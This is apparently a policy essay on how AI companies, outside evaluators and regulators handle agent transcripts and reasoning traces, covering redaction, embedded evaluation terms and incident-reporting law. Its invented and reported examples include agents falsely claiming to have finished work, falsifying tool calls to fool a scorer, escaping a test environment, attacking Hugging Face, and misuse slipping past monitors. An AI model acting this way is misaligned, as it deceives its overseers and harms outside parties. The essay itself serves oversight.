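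Some records become more dangerous as models improve. A transcript in which an agent gets halfway through an attack may be useless to readers today, but next year's model might be able to finish the attack. Companies should therefore reassess old records when much stronger models appear, including records they once classed as harmless.

Security agencies already label documents by how widely they may be shared. The advisory on distillation is marked TLP:CLEAR, which lets recipients share it without restriction. Stricter labels in the same system limit sharing to a community, an organisation or named people. A label for AI records should also state the hazard, the event that will end the restriction and a review date, when the company would have to justify any extension. Without a review date, a software maker that never fixed a flaw could keep the evidence secret indefinitely.

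### Six invented records, sorted

The restrictions in this table apply to public release. People who have to fix a problem should get the details they need immediately.

| Record | Hazard | What redaction removes | Evidence lost | When the restriction ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The roofing run | Use of Tom's password; exposure of his surgery | The password, names and medical details | Almost none | Password: when Tom changes it. Personal details: never |
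| A test in which an agent escapes through an unpatched flaw in backup software that hospitals use | Attacks on hospitals | The commands, their results and the location of the flaw | How difficult the escape was and whether the flaw was new | When most hospitals have installed the patch; review after 90 days |
| A trace that works out part of a way to make a virus more dangerous, followed by a refusal | Help with a biological weapon | The technical passage | Whether the method would have worked | No set end; specialists review it every year |
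| 300 misuse chats that a monitor missed, with scores | Evasion of the monitor; reuse of the prompts | The chats and individual scores, leaving totals by type | Why the monitor missed them | When the monitor catches these chats and new variants, and the prompts no longer work |
| 40,000 raw traces from a new model's coding tasks | Distillation | Everything except summaries and a sample of 100 traces | Rare remarks and how often they occur | When open-weight models match the model on these tasks |
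| A test in which an agent falsely claims to have finished a spreadsheet of made-up sales figures | None | Nothing | None | No restriction |

Releasing the spreadsheet record may embarrass the company because its agent lied, but embarrassment isn't a hazard. A reader can't use the transcript to attack anyone, the sales figures are fictional, and one such transcript is far too little to train a competing model. If the company still wants to withhold the record, it should have to give another reason.

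The redacted hospital transcript would still show that the agent left the test without permission, but not how it escaped. Readers would need to know that to judge how worried to be, because finding a flaw that nobody knew about suggests a much more capable agent than copying an attack from a website does. Someone who has read the full version could tell them which of these the agent did. Hospitals should learn the name of the product as soon as they can act on it, for example by disconnecting the product from the internet.

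Releasing the technical passage in the virus trace may be harmful even though each fact in it has already appeared in a journal, because the model may have done the difficult part by selecting the right facts and putting them in order. The reviewer should compare the passage with what a reader could find already assembled. A biologist can then describe in general terms how serious the passage was, without repeating it.

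Releasing the 300 missed chats would show what the company's monitor misses and reveal prompts that also work on other companies' models. The company might fix its monitor in a month, but the prompts might still work elsewhere. It should warn the other companies before it publishes anything, and it may have to withhold the prompts long after it can safely discuss the monitor.

Releasing only a small sample of the 40,000 coding traces would protect the company's methods, but a small sample is a poor way to look for rare misbehaviour. If one trace in 1,000 included a remark by the model that it was planning to cheat, the full set would contain about 40 such remarks, but a random sample of 100 traces would have only about a 10% chance of including any. Searching the full set on the company's own machines would find far more of them, and the searcher would need to take away only the count and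 a few short quotations.

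## Giving outside evaluators access

If a company searches its own traces and announces finding 40 remarks about cheating, outsiders have to take its word for the number. An outside evaluator could run the search instead, but the result is worth little if the company picks the traces or can delete awkward findings from the report. The value of the evaluation therefore depends heavily on the terms the two sides agree on before it starts.

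### From testing finished models to working inside the company

Until recently, outsiders mostly tested the final version of a model shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that this is too late. Companies use models internally long before releasing them, and the behaviour behind the Hugging Face attack arose well before any final version existed. Much also depends on company procedures that nobody can learn about by testing a model, such as whether the company's monitors cover every place where the model runs.

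From 2025, METR also reviewed Anthropic's own arguments that its models posed little risk. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic provided redacted and unredacted drafts, other documents, written answers and interviews with staff. For a report from February 2026, METR saw five passages missing from the public version and got answers to more than two dozen questions. In these reviews, METR looked for flaws in arguments whose subject Anthropic had already chosen.

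METR set the questions itself for its Frontier Risk Report of May 2026. It wanted to know whether agents inside an AI company had the means, motive and opportunity to cause harm on purpose. METR announced that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let it test internal models, read the models' reasoning traces and see non-public evidence about how the companies control their agents. According to Neal & Leroy, METR's law firm, each company received a private report, and METR published a report of more than 300 pages covering all four.

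In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, went further and committed the company to giving a team of outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access". *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) quotes the commitment, in which Amodei compares such evaluators to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, made the same commitment on September 12.

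Anthropic began first, announcing in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) on October 15 that a METR team had started work. On November 16, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four evaluators: METR, Apollo Research, the nonprofit research lab Transluce, and Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of models.

| Evaluator and company | People and time | What they can see | Limits on publication |
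|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six people, from October 2026 | Internal tools and information, much as an employee would | Anthropic can require redactions but can't veto the conclusions |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six people for four months | Selected models, training data, test results, monitoring systems and the behaviour they flagged | OpenAI can request redactions; special rule for what staff say |
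| Transluce at OpenAI | Staff approved by OpenAI, for six weeks | A handful of models with raw traces, selected tests, many transcripts | OpenAI can request redactions; no results on internal-only models |

OpenAI's pilot gives outside evaluators less access than Altman pledged. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes it as much more restrictive than the "employee level" access he had promised, and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that its access isn't comparable to an employee's. OpenAI presents the pilot as fulfilling the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies pledged to work with independent evaluators. Mowshowitz finds that plausible, but notes that the Accord asks for much less than Altman offered. He also credits OpenAI for choosing credible partners when nobody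 was forcing it to. Transluce and OpenAI plan to follow the pilot with a broader assessment in early 2027, which should show whether OpenAI is moving towards Altman's pledge.

### Which records, and who picks them

In July 2026, METR proposed what outsiders need to investigate a serious incident. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, investigators should be able to run every model involved and try to reproduce its behaviour in similar situations. They should get complete transcripts, or the environments needed to reconstruct them, and be able to interview staff. They should also be able to have AI classifiers search the training data and count how often similar misbehaviour occurred there.

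For more thorough inquiries, METR suggested ablation tests, in which researchers remove part of the training data, train the model again and check whether the behaviour disappears. This is the best way to show that a particular part of training caused the behaviour. It is also expensive, so companies would probably agree to it only for smaller models or a late stage of training. METR acknowledged that a full investigation could take weeks or months, and suggested narrower ones to establish the basic facts sooner. The Hugging Face investigators got only two of the items on METR's list, transcripts and interviews.

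METR's new assessment at OpenAI comes closer to the proposal. It covers misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run so far of reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model earns rewards for completing tasks. Under the terms that Mowshowitz quotes, METR can query saved versions of the model from different points in the run and read monitoring records and transcripts from training and testing. It sets its own priorities within the agreed limits.

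One aim is to find failures that OpenAI's monitors missed, so METR needs more than the transcripts the monitors flagged. Suppose a training run produces 50,000 transcripts, the agent deceives its developers in 100 of them, and the monitors catch 60 of those. An evaluator that receives only the flagged transcripts won't see the other 40. A random sample of 3,000 transcripts from the run has about a 92% chance of containing at least one of them. Finding one would prove that the monitors miss some deception, but would give only a rough idea of how much. An evaluator should therefore ask for both the flagged transcripts and a random sample, and draw the sample itself.

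It is harder to check whether a company has reported all the incidents it knows about. The Frontier Risk Report documented 44 cases in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions. METR (2026) later explained that the cases came from public reports, its own tests and incidents that companies had disclosed to it privately. A company that searches hard for misbehaviour and reports it candidly will contribute more cases than one that doesn't look, so such counts are not a sound basis for ranking companies.

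Evaluators disagree about how to decide what they need to see. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that developers make specific safety claims and that evaluators try to verify or disprove them. One claim in Apollo's OpenAI pilot is that models have not attempted subversion (covertly working against their developers' intentions) during internal use. Testing that claim requires transcripts of internal use.

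Ajeya Cotra of METR, who took part in the Hugging Face investigation, considers this approach premature. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), she argues that companies' claims are currently too vague to verify and that no company makes public claims covering all the important questions. She would rather evaluators form hypotheses about the risks and look for evidence in many places, as scientists do.

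When a company makes specific claims, evaluators can more easily argue that their access is inadequate, because both sides can see which records are missing. But the company can keep a subject out of the evaluation by making no claim about it. An agreement could use the claims to set the minimum access and reserve some of the evaluators' time and computing power for questions they choose themselves.

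The evaluator will still discover during its work that it needs something else. Transluce can ask for more access during its six weeks, and OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will then publish what it requested, what OpenAI declined and how the refusals affected its conclusions. The right to disclose gaps in access seems to have helped the Hugging Face investigators get more data.

### Where evaluators read the records

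Most current arrangements keep evaluators on the company's premises. METR's team at Anthropic has a workspace and company equipment, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). OpenAI provides Transluce with devices and a temporary workspace. Working on site lowers the risk of a leak and lets a company show evaluators material it would not send them.

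It also makes the evaluator dependent on the company's computers. If the company logs every search, it can work out what the evaluator suspects before the evaluator has finished. The company needs such logs to detect theft, but it could restrict them to security staff who aren't involved in the evaluation. Transluce can also use some of its own software and tests on OpenAI's models, so it doesn't rely entirely on OpenAI's tools to find problems.

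An agreement should also let the evaluator come back to check the final draft against the records, which the Hugging Face investigators could not do.

### What staff may tell evaluators

Employees know things that aren't in any transcript, such as which alerts their team usually ignores. Apollo can talk to OpenAI's staff, but under the terms Mowshowitz quotes, it can't publish information from those discussions unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to attest, Apollo can disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions.

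There is a reasonable case for this rule, since an employee's remark over lunch may be wrong or out of date. But asking for an attestation reveals to OpenAI that somebody talked. If one of four engineers on a team tells Apollo that a monitor was off for a weekend, and Apollo asks for an attestation, OpenAI could easily guess who it was. Apollo could help protect the engineer by looking for the gap in the monitoring records instead, if its access covers them.

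Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) reported that the measures under discussion included having company employees observe embedded teams as they work. This would make private conversation even harder, because an engineer is unlikely to volunteer bad news in front of a colleague who may report it to a manager.

This became a practical concern when OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers. The Associated Press reported in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) that the company announced the dismissals of Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni on October 9. OpenAI called their conduct a "breach of trust", said an investigation had found that they broke its policies on handling sensitive information, and said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

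The three dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak, who led the 2025 paper on the monitorability of reasoning traces, reported being told that the problem was how he had communicated with METR, and said that talking to METR was part of his job. In a letter, the researchers said they feared that what OpenAI said about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

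Both accounts could be partly true. An employee could break a confidentiality policy by telling METR something METR needed for its work. To judge the dismissals fairly, an outsider would have to see what the researchers told METR and what the policy allowed at the time.

Whoever is right, employees who have read about the case may well say less to the next evaluator. A company could reduce this effect by giving staff a written list of subjects they may discuss with evaluators without asking permission, and naming someone to consult about the rest. The list would also protect the company, because an employee who ignored it could hardly claim to have misunderstood the rules. Mowshowitz reports that former OpenAI safety researchers find the conditions of OpenAI's pilot unacceptable.

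### Who pays

METR accepts no payment for its evaluations, but it does accept free access and tokens from companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. It relies on donations, and in August it reported in its *Updates* that it had raised around $71 million in commitments over six months. Transluce also takes no fee from OpenAI, though OpenAI covers the computing costs.

Other evaluators have closer commercial ties. Anthropic named Faculty, the AI arm of the consulting firm Accenture, as its first embedded evaluator. The Next Web, a technology news site, reported that Anthropic was paying Faculty and had acknowledged in the same announcement that this was not how it should work. Goodfire's work at OpenAI is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, though Goodfire will also publish findings. Mowshowitz thinks this resembles contract work. He also cites a press report that OpenAI considered buying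 Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down.

Anthropic's criteria for independence require more than refusing a fee. Evaluators also shouldn't hold equity in the company or depend on it. Gyges argues that METR fails a reasonable test of independence. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works out of a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges points out that an accountant who had lived with or dated the people under audit would generally have a conflict of interest. Gyges also argues that METR is too small for the job and objects that Anthropic can revoke any authority it grants.

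METR's later work counts somewhat against the suspicion that friendship makes it lenient. In October it called part of Anthropic's risk report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". The point about authority is harder to answer, because Anthropic could decline to invite METR back after a harsh report, which a bank can't do with its supervisor. A contract could make this more difficult by fixing the length of the evaluation in advance, allowing the company to end it early only for a security breach, and letting the evaluator publish the reason for any early end.

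### What a company may remove

The Frontier Risk Report let each company approve which non-public evidence METR disclosed, but gave companies no editorial control over the report. METR could therefore tell readers that a company's safeguards were weak, even if the company refused to let it disclose the incident that led to that conclusion.

Under this arrangement, non-public evidence stays secret until someone at the company approves its release. OpenAI's agreement with Transluce makes publication the default. OpenAI receives the report before publication and can request redactions of intellectual property and other non-public information. The difference matters when a company is busy or undecided, because a delay under the first arrangement keeps the evidence out of the report. Either kind of agreement should set a deadline for the company's reply.

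METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (October 2026) showed that withheld evidence can change a conclusion. It examined Anthropic's claim that, as of July, the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models was low. METR's best guess was that this was true, mainly because the models weren't capable enough to do such harm. It gave much less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training, and wasn't confident that the company's methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, METR thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

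Anthropic's public report alone would have given readers too favourable a view of the monitoring. METR could correct that view without describing the removed examples, because it could say whether they reflected well or badly on the monitoring. An evaluator should insist on this right. If METR had been able to say only that the company removed some text, readers could not have told whether that text was reassuring or alarming.

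Redaction was much heavier in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examined how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. Anthropic could redact any non-public information. METR could freely share its broadest conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR responded with a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. It warned that some of the redactions were hard even to describe without revealing the redacted information, and that much of the removed evidence had several plausible interpretations. Outside experts might have interpreted that evidence differently if they had been able to see it.

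A company's choice of words can also mislead. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions of Anthropic's August risk report. In the public version, Anthropic said that AI was making its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of ...". In the private version, its central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one indicator in the private report and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

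The public wording was accurate, but most readers would have guessed a figure well below 1.97. Only someone who had seen both versions could point this out. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from Anthropic's mid-July models were low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

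Apollo's terms let OpenAI ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence behind its conclusions, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. This restriction is useful but hard to enforce, because the same fact is often both confidential and embarrassing. A person with knowledge of past dealings told Reuters that what the companies consider crucial intellectual property can overlap with information needed to judge a model's risk. For instance, if a company spends 1% of its computing power on monitoring, that figure could interest a rival and worry the public.

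Transluce can take a dispute about redactions to OpenAI's executives and then to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which will also receive the complete, unredacted findings. The committee could therefore notice if OpenAI had hidden a serious problem by calling it a trade secret. But the committee is part of OpenAI's own governance, so outside readers will have to trust it.

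### Who decides what to publish

Amodei said in September that evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI agreed days later that they should have "editorial independence". But two people familiar with the talks told Reuters that both companies had sought significant control in private over what evaluators could publish. Stan (2026), in *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says*, adds that the companies sought this control until at least October 5. By October 8, according to one of the two people, Anthropic's talks with some evaluators had moved on.

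Anthropic replied that the account didn't describe all its work. It said that evaluators it had worked with before choose their own methods and decide what to publish, but that it keeps a right to review and approve new firms' reports while those firms learn how its models work. OpenAI said that it didn't want to approve whole reports, that it usually removes confidential details, and that evaluators can disclose when it has made large cuts.

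Anthropic concedes a lot in its reply. New evaluators make mistakes, and the company is often best placed to catch them, but it could do so by commenting on a draft. A right to approve the report also lets the company withhold a correct finding, and new firms have the least reputation to support them in a dispute. If Faculty counts as a new firm, Anthropic both pays it and approves its reports. METR is in a stronger position because Anthropic can't veto its conclusions, according to *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026).

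Transluce has editorial control over its report on OpenAI, but it can't publish results about internal-only models, even though it will have access to at least one. Most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face ran on an internal-only model. If an evaluator under these terms had discovered that model's behavior in June, it could have warned OpenAI and the committee, but not Hugging Face or anyone else outside.

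OpenAI could defend the exception by arguing that results about an unreleased model may reveal the company's future products. A narrower rule would address that concern. Evaluators could leave out the model's name and its scores on ordinary tasks, and still publish any finding that it had attacked outsiders or evaded its monitors.

There can also be good reasons to delay publication. OpenAI's protocols provide for responsible disclosure periods, which normally give a company time to fix a flaw before the public learns of it. These periods need an end date, as do the restrictions on dangerous records.

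Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) treats an evaluator's right to publicly explain the conditions and limitations of its work as an essential part of the access agreement. An evaluator with that right can report honestly even if its access is fairly poor, and readers can decide how much to rely on the report.

### Trade secrets against open evidence

The companies' best argument for controlling publication is that an evaluator with deep access learns things a competitor would pay for. Anthropic says it can't publish everything relevant to safety because some of it could help malicious actors and some is commercially sensitive, such as information about computing power and training. It describes evaluators as a way around this problem because they can see the evidence and report reasoned conclusions.

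Companies also worry that embedded evaluators could take a training method to a rival. One proposal Reuters described would stop evaluators embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. OpenAI's protocols include conflict disclosures and cool-off periods, which normally keep someone from working with competitors for a while after the work ends.

Rules like these do less harm if they apply to individuals. If Anthropic could bar a whole organisation from working with OpenAI, METR would have to choose between the two companies, and nobody could repeat the four-company comparison of May 2026. If the rules apply only to individuals, METR can send different people to each company and keep them from sharing what they learn. Small evaluators would find this harder, because few have a second team with the right skills.

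Cotra, who makes the main case for openness, argues that AI companies need to know in detail how others train and monitor models before they can agree on safety standards. Competitors find it very difficult to share such details privately, so in practice they learn from one another's publications. Open evidence would also let scientists outside the companies, who have less to gain from rapid progress, join the discussion. It would expose lenient or incompetent evaluators too, because readers could check their reasoning.

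Cotra wants detailed disclosures, but the companies want to limit the detail because an account of one company's methods is useful to its rivals. Sharing is easier to accept when the methods concern safety. If Google copied a good monitor from OpenAI, the public would be safer and OpenAI would lose little. Evidence about how AI speeds up research is much more sensitive, because the facts that reveal the risk may also help a rival go faster. Anthropic gave this reason for its redactions in October, saying they were aimed at information "that could accelerate other AI developers".

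This is a good reason to withhold a description of how Anthropic's agents run experiments. It is a weaker reason to withhold a single figure such as 1.97, from which a rival could learn that a speed-up is possible but not how to achieve it. An evaluator can ask the company to apply the test line by line, so that it doesn't cut a measurement from the report just because the measurement appears beside a secret method.

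Cotra accepts that intellectual property and limited time rule out complete openness. The Hugging Face report described its methods but didn't include the prompts or code. Cotra thinks a careful reader can interpret the incident about as well as the report's authors can. That seems slightly optimistic, since OpenAI let the report include only thirty raw excerpts. Still, its readers are in a far better position than people reading about Anthropic's research speed.

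### Keeping evaluators from becoming the leak

An evaluator that works with several companies is an attractive target because a thief could get material from all of them in one place. METR (2026) described its precautions in February. It sorts information into six levels of confidentiality. When a company gives it an unreleased model, staff refer to the model by an animal codename, such as "playful-panda", even when everyone in the conversation knows which model it is. Only the researchers evaluating the model can query it or see its outputs.

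New METR staff practise answering awkward questions in mock interviews. METR warns them about leaks that are easy to overlook, such as a revealing meeting title on the screen outside a conference room. Denying that METR has access to a model is also risky, because people can then infer that it has access when it doesn't deny it. Staff are not allowed to bet on public prediction markets about subjects they might have inside knowledge of.

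The policy also restricts what staff can say about AI companies. They may discuss specific points using public information, but outside official communications, METR asks them to avoid sweeping judgements, such as that one company is far behind another. This protects the companies' secrets and METR's relations with them. It also means that if a company redacts something from the official report, the public is unlikely to learn about it from METR staff elsewhere, such as on a podcast.

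These precautions didn't prevent two security incidents in 2026, which METR (2026) disclosed in August. In March, a researcher without access to sensitive data put a tool for managing agents on a personal cloud server. The tool, largely written by AI, had a flaw that silently turned off the login page. An attacker found the server and asked an agent for its API key, the code that gives access to a company's models. Over three weeks, the attacker used the key to spend about $600,000 worth of credits.

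METR was slow to notice the stolen key's use because it often runs huge evaluations, and its usage dashboard didn't show everyone the relevant data. The credits were also free, so METR had no spending limit and received no bill that could have alerted it. Companies that donate computing power to evaluators should still set a limit. The key gave access only to public models.

In May, METR received a tip that hackers were targeting it for money, possibly to get access to the most advanced models. The hackers used AI agents to search its systems for weaknesses and tried to trick its staff into giving up their logins. Around the same time, METR's public transcript viewer had a bug that could have exposed unpublished evaluation data. The viewer's database was supposed to cover only non-sensitive models, but someone had accidentally included output from sensitive ones. The hackers had tried the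 faulty part of the viewer in passing, but METR found no sign that they had discovered the bug. METR paid a reward to the independent security researcher who alerted it to the problem.

METR puts hidden reasoning traces and unreleased models in the second most sensitive of its four categories of company data. The top category covers training methods, release dates and internal incidents. METR believes attackers got nothing from either category. It has since hired a security lead and moved its public applications to separate systems.

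The incidents support the companies' preference for keeping the most sensitive records on their own premises, where a mistake in METR's transcript viewer couldn't expose them. They don't justify denying evaluators access altogether, since AI companies have leaked stored chats through equally simple mistakes. Where an evaluator needs to hold copies, the agreement should specify which records it may keep, when it must delete them and how quickly it must report a break-in. The company should also have to report its own break-ins to the evaluator, because an intruder could alter the records the evaluator is relying on.

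## Giving regulators and legislators access

An evaluator under contract sees only what the company has agreed to show. A government can pass a law giving its officials a right to the records without the company's agreement, but few have. Most existing rules leave the transcripts with the company and at most require it to describe what happened.

| Rules | Can officials demand logs or reasoning traces? | What triggers access | Who has to protect what they receive |
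|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Logs, but traces only if the system logs them | A reasoned request, from December 2027 at the earliest | The authority that asked |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Very probably both | A check on compliance, or an inquiry into a large-scale risk | The European Commission |
| California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act | No, only a short report | A "critical safety incident" | The state agency |
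| Alabama's consumer protection law | Yes, by subpoena | A suspected deceptive practice | The attorney general's office |
| US voluntary framework | Unknown, because the text is secret | The planned release of a leading model | Unknown |
| FRONTIER Act (a bill in Congress) | Partly, through private verifiers | A request, once a verifier has reported | The Commerce and Justice departments |
| United Kingdom | No | The company's consent | The AI Security Institute |

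### The European Union

The AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, has separate rules for AI systems and for the general-purpose models behind them. Its logging duties cover high-risk systems, such as software that ranks job applicants. Article 12 requires these systems to be able to record events automatically, so that people can later identify risks and check how the systems operated. Article 19 requires the provider, the company that develops the system, to keep the logs it controls for at least six months. Article 26 sets the same minimum for the deployer, the organisation that uses the system. Other laws, especially on data protection, can change these periods. Article 21 lets a national authority obtain the provider's logs through a reasoned request.

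None of these articles mentions reasoning traces. A recruitment tool could probably comply by logging inputs, outputs and times and discarding the trace. The roofing company's bookkeeping agent probably wouldn't count as high-risk. Six months is also short, given that Anthropic took about seven months to find its January incident.

The logging duties don't apply yet. An amendment known as the AI Omnibus took effect on July 27, 2026. According to the National Law Review, it moved the start date for stand-alone high-risk systems from August 2, 2026 to December 2, 2027. For AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices, the duties start on August 2, 2028. The law firm Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) adds that the amendment expands the enforcement role of the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models.

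The powers over general-purpose models, such as GPT and Claude, have applied since August 2, 2026. Article 91 lets the Commission demand the documents a provider must keep under the Act, plus any further information it needs to check compliance. Under Article 92, the AI Office can evaluate a model if that information is insufficient, or to investigate a systemic risk, meaning a risk of large-scale harm from the most capable models. It can demand access to the model through an API or other technical means, including source code, and the Commission can appoint outside experts to carry out the evaluation. A provider that refuses or supplies misleading information risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

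Article 91 is broad enough to cover raw traces, though a company could argue that a sample would be enough. It is less clear whether these powers cover models that never reach customers, because the Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. OpenAI could argue that the exemption covers most of the Hugging Face evidence, which came from an unreleased research model, but not the records of agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol.

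The EU's Code of Practice, published in July 2025, describes how providers of general-purpose models can comply with the AI Act. Signing is voluntary. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed, and Meta refused. For models with systemic risk, signatories promise to give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the most capable version on the market and to its chains of thought. Evaluators should also get the version with the fewest safeguards. A company can skip independent evaluation if it shows the model is as safe as one already assessed.

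The Code also sets deadlines for reporting serious incidents to the AI Office. A signatory has two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for most other serious harm. Each period starts when the company learns that its model was involved. OpenAI linked the Hugging Face attack to its agents on July 20, so if the Code covered the attack, the first report was due by July 25. Signatories must analyse the root cause and keep their documentation for at least five years.

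Under Article 78, officials may request only what is strictly necessary, must protect trade secrets and secure the data, and must delete it when they no longer need it. The article also allows them to share information with countries outside the EU that have signed confidentiality agreements. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) argues that the United States should use this provision, because the AI Office may soon have information about American companies that American officials lack.

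### Why California received no incident report

California's SB 53 has been in force since January 1, 2026. As CalMatters (2025) explained, it requires developers of large models to publish their safety frameworks and to report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days. If an incident could cause imminent death or injury, developers must report it within 24 hours. Each violation of a published framework can bring a fine of up to $1 million.

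The reporting rule did not apply to the Hugging Face attack, its first major test. Jonathan Snow of the Governor's Office of Emergency Services, which receives the reports, testified at a hearing on August 10 that the attack "did not meet the threshold", according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site.

The reason is the definition of a critical safety incident, which has four categories. According to a California State Assembly committee analysis, two of them count only if someone is hurt or killed: theft of or tampering with a model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour), and loss of control of a model. Another covers harm from a catastrophic risk, which means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. The attack caused no such harm.

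The remaining possibility is deception, which requires a model to deceive its developer in order to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, outside an evaluation designed to elicit this behaviour, and in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. In July, Arnold and Llerena thought the agents might have deceived OpenAI, but public reports didn't reveal whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing. ExploitGym was designed to test hacking skill rather than deception, so the condition about evaluations was arguably met. Arnold and Llerena considered increased risk the hardest condition to satisfy, because nobody was injured and the financial damage was limited.

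Better evidence of deception came out on August 26, 16 days after Snow testified, when the outside investigators reported that agents had falsified tool calls to fool a scorer. It might not have changed the outcome, since the risk condition would still have been in doubt. But it shows a flaw in SB 53, which gives the emergency office no power to ask for reasoning traces even though a company's duty to report can depend on what its agents wrote in them. The company first decides whether it must report, and the state has little means of checking that decision.

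The state wouldn't have learned much from a report anyway. Under SB 53, a report must include the date, a short description, the reason the incident qualifies and whether it involved internal use of a model. Large developers must also send the state regular summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. Under the text reproduced by Counsel Stack, only staff with a specific need to know can see reports on internal use. At the August hearing, Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan said it was unclear whether anyone was complying with the law.

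New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 define a critical safety incident in the same way, according to Arnold and Llerena, so they very likely would not have covered the attack either. New York's law takes effect in January 2027 and gives companies 72 hours to report.

Arnold and Llerena would require a report when an event was unexpected, revealed advanced capabilities in a dangerous field, or exposed a safety or security failure. The Hugging Face attack met all three criteria. A trigger this broad is reasonable if the first report is short. A company busy stopping an attack could send a simple notice and add the details later. Officials would then need powers to investigate the cases that turn out to matter, because nobody can list every useful record in advance.

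State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, told Mission Local that his earlier bill, SB 1047, would have covered the incident. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed that bill in 2024. The bill would also have required annual outside audits, which might have helped more than another reporting rule. OpenAI opposed SB 1047 but has since called for strengthening SB 53.

### What Alabama demanded

State attorneys general can subpoena records without waiting for an incident report. On August 20, Alabama's attorney general issued *Subpoena Duces Tecum #26-0007* (Alabama Attorney General, 2026) under the state's law against deceptive trade practices, with 16 requests and a deadline of September 14. New York's attorney general had already subpoenaed OpenAI in June on behalf of 42 states, according to *42 States Subpoena OpenAI, Days After Its Trillion-Dollar IPO Filing* (Harvey, 2026).

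The Alabama requests cover logs and reasoning traces without using either term. One is for all documents relating to the July intrusion or the model testing that led to it, and the subpoena defines a document as a record of any kind, in every version. This includes raw traces, monitoring scores, and the messages agents left for one another. Other requests cover every other intrusion by an OpenAI model, OpenAI's safety measures for the tests, and any notes that models left for future versions of themselves. OpenAI must also preserve relevant records and explain any it has destroyed.

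This is far more than OpenAI showed the outside investigators, and an attorney general can also question the company's safeguards and internal response. But a subpoena this broad is easy to challenge. The Next Web's *Alabama wants the name of everyone at OpenAI* points out that the subpoena is based on a state consumer law, yet none of its requests mentions Alabama's consumers or conduct directed at the state.

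In the eighth request, the attorney general's office asks OpenAI to name everyone who has raised a concern about the safety or security of any model testing. The office may want witnesses, but employees could take the request as a warning that if they write down a concern, their name may end up in a government file. In a letter earlier in August, Alabama and 14 other states had asked OpenAI to protect whistleblowers, so the office was presumably aware of the problem. It could have asked for the concerns first, with names removed, and then sought the names of the few people it needed to interview.

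The subpoena's format requirements were written for office documents. OpenAI must supply images of each page, with no more than 1,000 images in a folder, on discs or hard drives. If the roughly 1,300 transcripts that METR's team received averaged a million tokens each, and a page held 650 tokens, the transcripts would fill two million pages, or 2,000 folders. The subpoena also requires searchable text, which the office could have a model read. It allows the two sides to agree on another format, and an investigator should ask for the original data files, which preserve the order of an agent's steps and the links between tool calls and results.

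The definitions, instructions and requests include no terms on who in Alabama may read the records or how the office will secure them. Since the records include working attacks, OpenAI would have good reason to ask for such terms before it hands anything over.

### The secret federal framework and the FRONTIER Act

A June 2026 executive order called for a voluntary framework under which the US government gets access to leading models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaims any licensing requirement, but Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026) calls the result a licensing system in practice. On June 12, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on July 1. That action would make it hard for most companies to refuse a voluntary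 request.

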